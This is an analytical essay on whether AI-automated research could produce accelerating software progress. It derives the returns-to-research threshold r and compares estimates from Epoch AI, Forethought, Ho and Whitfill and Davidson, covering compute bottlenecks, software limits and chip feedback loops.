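With Greenblatt's weights and no extra compute, a 2.5-fold speed-up in labour makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If methods supply 60% of the growth in effective compute, overall progress would then be about 1.4 times as fast, well short of METR's 1.9. The difference could come from AI's help with tasks other than coding, extra experiments, or improvements unrelated to AI. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's code output was only 2.5 times its old level, which fits METR's view that AI wasn't the main cause at first.

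### Why lines of code are a poor count of ideas

AI systems often write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same functions, its useful output has risen only 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the speed-up falls to about two. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise in output than this, because output kept rising sharply after AI was already writing most of the code.

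People also write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and a second full statistical analysis done only to check one result. Such code has some value, but each line may be worth only a small fraction of a line that researchers used to write. Some researchers may also write more code because they enjoy it more than they used to.

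The amount of code written, even useful code, doesn't measure discoveries. A developer may need to change only two settings to adopt the Chinchilla rule, model size and the amount of training text, while a failed experiment can take thousands of lines. More code mostly lets researchers test more ideas, and how many of those tests lead to better models depends on the quality of the ideas and the available compute.

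A company could count ideas more directly by recording each method it adopts and measuring its compute-equivalent gain at a fixed scale. If the company also recorded whether a person or an AI system proposed each method, and how much experiment compute was used to find it, outsiders could estimate the contributions of AI labour and compute without relying on lines of code.

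## Returns to research effort and forecasts of takeoff

If AI labour has sped up research at Anthropic, the better models that result should speed it up further. But researchers use up the easier ideas first, so each new improvement takes more work. Whether AI progress would accelerate on its own depends on which effect is stronger, and forecasters express the balance between them as a single number, r, called the returns to research.

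### Deriving the threshold

The knowledge production function introduced earlier relates progress to research input I and to the level A that the technology has reached:

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

Let A be software efficiency, measured as the amount of AI labour a company gets from each unit of compute. Once AI systems do all the research, research input is proportional to A multiplied by the stock of compute. If that stock is fixed, I = c·A for some constant c, and

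growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but more and more slowly, and if r is exactly 1, it improves at a constant percentage rate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls accelerating progress "foom" and slowing progress "fizzle", borrowing Ajeya Cotra's terms.

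When r is above 1, the equation predicts infinite efficiency after 1/((λ−β)·g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. Suppose efficiency triples in the first year (g = 1.1), λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Then r is 1.2 and the equation diverges after about nine years. Doubling both λ and β leaves r at 1.2 but halves the time to about four and a half years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on the size of the exponents and the initial growth rate. Real software would reach some limit long before it became infinitely efficient.

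### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual way to estimate r needs only two growth rates. If efficiency and research input have both grown at constant percentage rates, the right side of the first equation must have stayed constant. This requires λ·g_I = β·g_A, where g_I and g_A are the growth rates of input and efficiency, so

r = g_A / g_I

If efficiency doubles twice each time research input doubles once, r is 2.

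Suppose a company's research labour grows 1.6-fold a year, its experiment compute grows 4-fold, and the two have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in a Cobb-Douglas function. Research input then grows at a continuous annual rate of 0.6 × ln 1.6 + 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.84. If efficiency triples each year, its growth rate is ln 3, or 1.10, so r is 1.10 / 0.84 = 1.31.

That figure is too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which labour grows but experiment compute doesn't. Research input then rises only as A to the power 0.6, so progress accelerates only if 0.6r exceeds 1. By this estimate, 0.6r is 0.6 × 1.31, or 0.79, and progress would slow down. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, r is 2.75 and 0.6r is 1.65, so progress would accelerate.

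The weight on compute matters as much as the efficiency estimate. For each of three weights, the table shows r with compute held fixed and how fast efficiency would need to have grown for r to reach 1.

| Weight on compute | r if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | r if efficiency grows 10-fold a year | Yearly efficiency growth needed for r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 2.82 | 2.3-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 1.65 | 4.0-fold |
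| 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 26-fold |

All three thresholds lie within Anson Ho's 2- to 50-fold range for efficiency growth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, which would put r almost exactly at 1 with a weight of 0.4.

These calculations also treat a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of AI labour. A company could use the same gain to train a more capable model, which might add more labour than doubling the number of copies of the old one. If each doubling of training efficiency were worth two doublings of labour, the threefold case in the middle row would rise from 0.79 to 1.58.

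### Epoch's estimates for other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for the US economy and for five kinds of software. Two of the five are old branches of computing. SAT solvers determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under given constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

| Field | r | Uncertainty | r from dividing growth rates |
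|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 if λ is positive | 0.27 |
| Stockfish (chess) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |

The ranges for the last four fields are 90% intervals. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency growth and a count of publishing authors. They combined these with a very broad prior, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37. The data narrowed the range a great deal, but they could not test whether the equation fitted with only one observation per field.

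The highest estimate also has some of the weakest data behind it. Erdil and colleagues estimated a two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining Moore's law with a paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The two machine learning estimates have a different problem. They measure training compute and the number of examples needed for learning, but the threshold requires a measure of AI labour per unit of compute.

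Epoch AI therefore gives most weight to Stockfish, which has by far the most detailed data. Epoch AI describes the result as weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. The estimate doesn't rule out an explosion, because it is only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

Stockfish also shows that the usual way to estimate returns, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, can be badly wrong. Its efficiency grew 55% a year while testing grew 23%, which gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. The method works only if the two growth rates have settled into a steady ratio. A team that never grew, for example, would still make some progress, but dividing by its growth rate of zero would give infinite returns. When data allow, it is better to compare efficiency with cumulative research,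 which keeps growing even if the team doesn't.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate after AI systems take over the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) extends their work, starting from Epoch's estimate for computer vision and making several adjustments.

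| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Doubled | More efficient training can produce smarter models | 2.8 |
| Raised by 45% | Fine-tuning, better prompts and other gains after pretraining | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Experiment compute would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiplied by 9/16 | Researchers could no longer try methods at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
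| Reduced by 0.5 | Easy improvements will run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The factor of two is based on small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition takes to double. Epoch estimates 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown, who kept the target fixed at AlexNet's accuracy, found 16 months.

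Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6 around the median of 1.2, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. Without the two upward adjustments, the median would be 0.41, and a range of the same width on the logarithmic scale would give only a 10% chance.

Some upward adjustment is reasonable, since smarter researchers contribute more than extra copies of existing ones. Forethought also gives an estimate that ignores this benefit and counts only gains in how efficiently a model runs. It gets an r of 1 to 2 and concludes that values above 1 are still fairly likely. But this estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments. Applying them in the same proportions would lower the range to about 0.3–0.6, so the case for an explosion seems to depend on the value of greater intelligence.

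### Forethought's forecast

The follow-up model simulates what happens after AI systems replace every researcher at a company. It assumes that compute stays fixed and that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each person, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The main inputs are the initial speed-up in software progress, how far software is from its limits, and r.

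Surveys of AI researchers suggest that this much labour would speed up software progress by a factor of 10 to 28. A simple calculation gives 15. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, if labour has half the weight in research. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

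Under the model's assumption that software has recently provided half of all AI progress, six years of software progress at the old rate counts as three years of AI progress overall. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3.

The table compares the model's results with a simpler calculation that uses the same range of initial speed-ups but has no feedback and no limit on software, so progress jumps to its new pace and stays there.

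| Outcome | Forethought's model | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within a year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within a year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same with and without feedback, because the cases in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it slows. These results therefore mostly reflect the initial speed-up. Feedback matters much more over four months, when only accelerating progress can produce the most extreme outcomes.

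Even with r above 1, acceleration can be slow. In the model, each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next doubling by a factor of

2^(p·(1/r − 1))

where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of AI labour doubles. At Forethought's median values, an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. At that rate, software would need to improve about a million-fold before progress was twice as fast. With an r of 2.5, it would need to improve about 50-fold. Someone who learned only that r was slightly above 1 would therefore have little reason to expect a sudden takeoff.

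Forethought tested two variants of the model. Allowing time to retrain each new generation of AI hardly changes the results. Simulating a gradual build-up to full automation leaves the chance of three years' progress within a year at 59%, but raises the chance of ten years' progress to 32%. That version starts earlier, when r is higher and software is further from its limits.

Forethought's forecasts fall between those of other writers. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. The research behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid takeoff, predicts a faster explosion than Forethought does. By a rough calculation, Forethought gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median forecast.

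### Whether past progress was steady

Dividing growth rates assumes that efficiency and research input have grown steadily for long enough to reach a balance. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) make this assumption for language models but warn that the evidence for it is weak. For example, reasoning models may have sped up progress.

When the growth rate of research input changes, efficiency growth adjusts gradually, closing the gap at a rate of about β·g_A. If β is 0.25 and efficiency triples every year, it takes about two and a half years to get halfway to the new growth rate. AI companies expanded enormously after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so measurements from the next few years could combine rapid hiring with efficiency gains that hadn't yet responded to it, which would make estimates of r too low.

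Counting only a few companies could also make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill note that AI companies use ideas from universities, where researchers and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the growth rate of research input and raise the estimate of r. But the amount of relevant research outside the companies is hard to measure. For instance, transformers use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision research, but most computer vision papers have not contributed to language models.

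The direction of the bias is uncertain because other errors would make r look too high. The best-known efficiency estimates come from comparing released models, and any growth in compute misattributed to better methods would inflate the numerator of r.

### Compute bottlenecks

Ho and Whitfill estimated r using OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. They put continuous yearly growth rates at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending, which they put between 59% and 75%. Research input then grew at a rate of 1.15, which gives an r of about 0.96. With compute fixed, only the one-third weight on staff counts, so r falls to about 0.32.

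They apply the same threefold cut to their estimates from counts of published papers. This lowers the central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from above 1 to below 1, though the uncertainty is large enough that some of the true values could still be above 1.

Forethought cuts r by a quarter to correct for the same problem, but that cut looks too small. In the worked example above, counting only researchers gives an r of 1.10 / ln 1.6 = 2.34. The correct figure with compute fixed is 0.79, about two-thirds lower. A cut of a quarter would be enough if experiment compute had grown only about 1.26-fold a year.

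Forethought justifies the smaller cut by arguing that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the best current models, and that growing compute didn't let companies run more of them. This is reasonable, but if labour substitutes for experiments of that size as poorly as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, research input would hit a ceiling, and progress would eventually slow even if r were 10.

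The history of AI is some evidence against such a strict ceiling. If the number of large experiments stayed constant and extra researchers were useless without more of these experiments, progress should have slowed as the easy ideas ran out, but there is little sign that it did. However, models also became larger over this period, which may have given researchers new ideas to find.

The production function may not hold at these speeds. Ho and Whitfill point out that it has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make progress almost instantly. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative that limits how much a sudden increase in research can achieve at a given level of software, though its parameters are harder to estimate.

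The function also treats an improvement in AI quality as an increase in the number of AI systems. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would contribute almost nothing to research, while a few systems much smarter than any person might contribute a great deal. Ho and Whitfill think this could raise or lower r, because research output may have grown much more slowly if that output is intelligence rather than efficiency.

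They argue that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of existing data. For instance, a company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovered. This would measure the weight on compute more directly than budget shares, which reflect it only if companies divide their spending efficiently.

### Distance to the limits of software

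An explosion in software progress can't be large if software is already close to its limits. Forethought estimates that when AI first automates research, training could still become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient. The first part of this estimate comes from comparing AI with people. If a person's brain does the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, and the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently as the AI. Forethought widens this figure to a range of 100 to a million.

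The second part is how much room there is beyond human learning, and most of the uncertainty lies there. Forethought multiplies guesses about several possible improvements:

- Longer training relative to the size of the brain: 10 to 100,000 times.
- More time spent on relevant material: 3 to 10 times.
- Better teaching material: 3 to 300 times.
- Freedom from the brain's physical constraints: 3 to 100 times.
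- Gains like those that separate the most able people from the rest: 3 to 10 times.
- Better learning algorithms: 3 to 30 times.
- Better coordination between copies: 3 to 10 times.

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives roughly 10⁴ and multiplying the high ends gives roughly 10¹⁴, but Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap.

The first item comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, which has about 10¹⁴ connections but receives only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this step. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example. Under the rule, the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

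Removing the Chinchilla comparison would lower the range beyond human learning from 10⁴–10¹⁴ to about 10³–10⁹. But Forethought had already lowered the upper end to 10¹⁰, so its forecast doesn't depend much on this comparison, although the other items are hardly more certain.

How returns fall as software approaches its limit may matter more than where the limit is. The model assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If the limit is eleven orders of magnitude away, progress stops accelerating after software has improved about 70-fold. Forethought acknowledges that returns could instead stay high until software is close to its limit, or collapse much sooner.

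### Gains that depended on growing compute

Past efficiency gains may also overstate what researchers could achieve with fixed compute, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a company discovers mixture-of-experts models, scales up its training runs a thousandfold and records a fourfold efficiency gain. The gain might have been only 1.1-fold in much smaller runs. Calculating r from the fourfold figure would therefore overestimate its value in a software intelligence explosion.

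Gundlach's team found that most efficiency gains in pretraining came from methods like this. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* includes the reaction that an explosion from software alone now seems unlikely, or at least would be quite slow.

In his November 2026 reply, Davidson accepts that scale dependence lowers r but argues that the effect is small. AI companies probably compare each new model with the methods they used a few months or a year earlier, so only a short period of scaling inflates the measured gain. Measuring the new methods at the old amount of compute removes this inflation. In his invented example of the 2025 and 2026 algorithms, the correction lowers the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold.

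His correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by 24%. In the worked example with tenfold yearly gains, r would fall from 1.65 to 1.26, and progress would still accelerate. The same correction could change the forecast if r started closer to the threshold.

The history of language models implies a bigger correction. Forethought estimates doubling times of 7 months with growing compute and 13 months with fixed compute. Applying the ratio of the two lowers r in the tenfold case to 0.89, so progress would slow down. Forethought's takeoff model already uses a nearly identical ratio, 9/16, so applying the correction to its r of 1.2 would count it twice.

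Davidson's milder correction suits measurements that companies make between successive models. He guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from such comparisons, and he asks companies to publish the figures. Estimates that compare today's models with much older methods need the larger correction.

Running new methods at the old scale also leaves a possible bias, because researchers may have found those methods only by having larger models to study. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale may open up a new pool of possible improvements. A company with fixed compute would eventually use up the current pool, and comparing two existing models can't show how soon that would happen.

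If some methods work only at larger scales, an intelligence explosion could become more likely later on. If training runs grew to 10³² FLOP before AI systems took over the research, those systems might find many methods that don't work at today's scale. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how many ideas remained.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

An AI takeoff could also involve better hardware. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and the amount of labour they provide is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance. Write r_S and r_H for the returns in the two fields. For both technologies to grow at constant rates, their growth rates g_S and g_H must satisfy

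g_S = r_S·(g_S + g_H)

g_H = r_H·(g_S + g_H)

Adding these equations gives the threshold r_S + r_H = 1. If the sum is larger than 1, progress accelerates, even if neither field could accelerate by itself. With an r_S of 0.79 for software, an r_H of only 0.21 for chip research would be enough to reach the threshold.

Historical returns in chip research look much higher than that. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year while Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort grew about 7%, which gives an r of around 5. Even a large correction for the equipment and test production that chip research needs would leave the sum well above 1. But companies have to build factories and install the new chips before they get any benefit, so this kind of takeoff would be slower than one from software alone.

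Erdil and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop for the whole economy. Research raises productivity, higher productivity lets people invest more, and the extra capital does more research. If a 1% increase in capital raises output by α%, growth accelerates when r + α exceeds 1. With their r of 0.25 for the US economy, α would have to be above 0.75. It is usually closer to a third, because most production also needs workers. If machines could do nearly all work, α would be close to 1, and growth would accelerate even with low returns to research.

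For this reason, Epoch AI thinks accelerating growth is likely if AI automates research and compute also keeps growing. It doesn't think the data provide strong evidence that software progress could accelerate with compute fixed.

### Which forecasts assume steady gains

Forethought's takeoff model assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, and it converts years of software progress into years of AI progress at a fixed rate. Ho and Whitfill's calculation assumes constant efficiency growth since 2022, and most of Epoch AI's estimates for other software use a single average rate. Epoch now says earlier work mostly failed to account for better data and for methods whose gains grow with scale.

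Some policy proposals make a similar assumption. One proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability will fall threefold each year. After five years, a run at the limit would be as useful as one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, which is partly why the proposal would also restrict research. But if much of that threefold gain depended on larger runs, the limit would stay effective longer. At 7/13 of the assumed rate, a run at the limit would be worth about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years.

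Another proposal, AI 2040, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought thinks this slowdown would be difficult to achieve, because larger runs would make scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to find.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on what produced past gains. The table shows the worked example, in which labour grows 1.6-fold a year and compute 4-fold, under different assumptions about the source of those gains. The weight on compute is 0.4 in every row except the first and third.

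| What produced past efficiency gains | r with compute fixed, 3-fold yearly gains | r with compute fixed, 10-fold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' ideas, with no need for experiment compute | 2.34 | 4.90 |
| Researchers and experiments | 0.79 | 1.65 |
| Mostly experiments (weight of 0.67 on compute) | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Researchers and experiments, with gains inflated by larger training runs | 0.42 | 0.89 |
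| Half from researchers and experiments, half from data that AI can't produce | 0.39 | 0.83 |

With threefold yearly gains, progress accelerates only if experiments hardly mattered. With tenfold gains, progress also accelerates in the second row, but not in the last three.

The values of r in the last row may be too low. Ho and Whitfill say they would consider an explosion less likely if most software progress came from better data, but add that AI systems could do much of the work of improving data. If AI could do all of that work as productively as other research, data would not affect the calculation, and r would return to the values in the second row.
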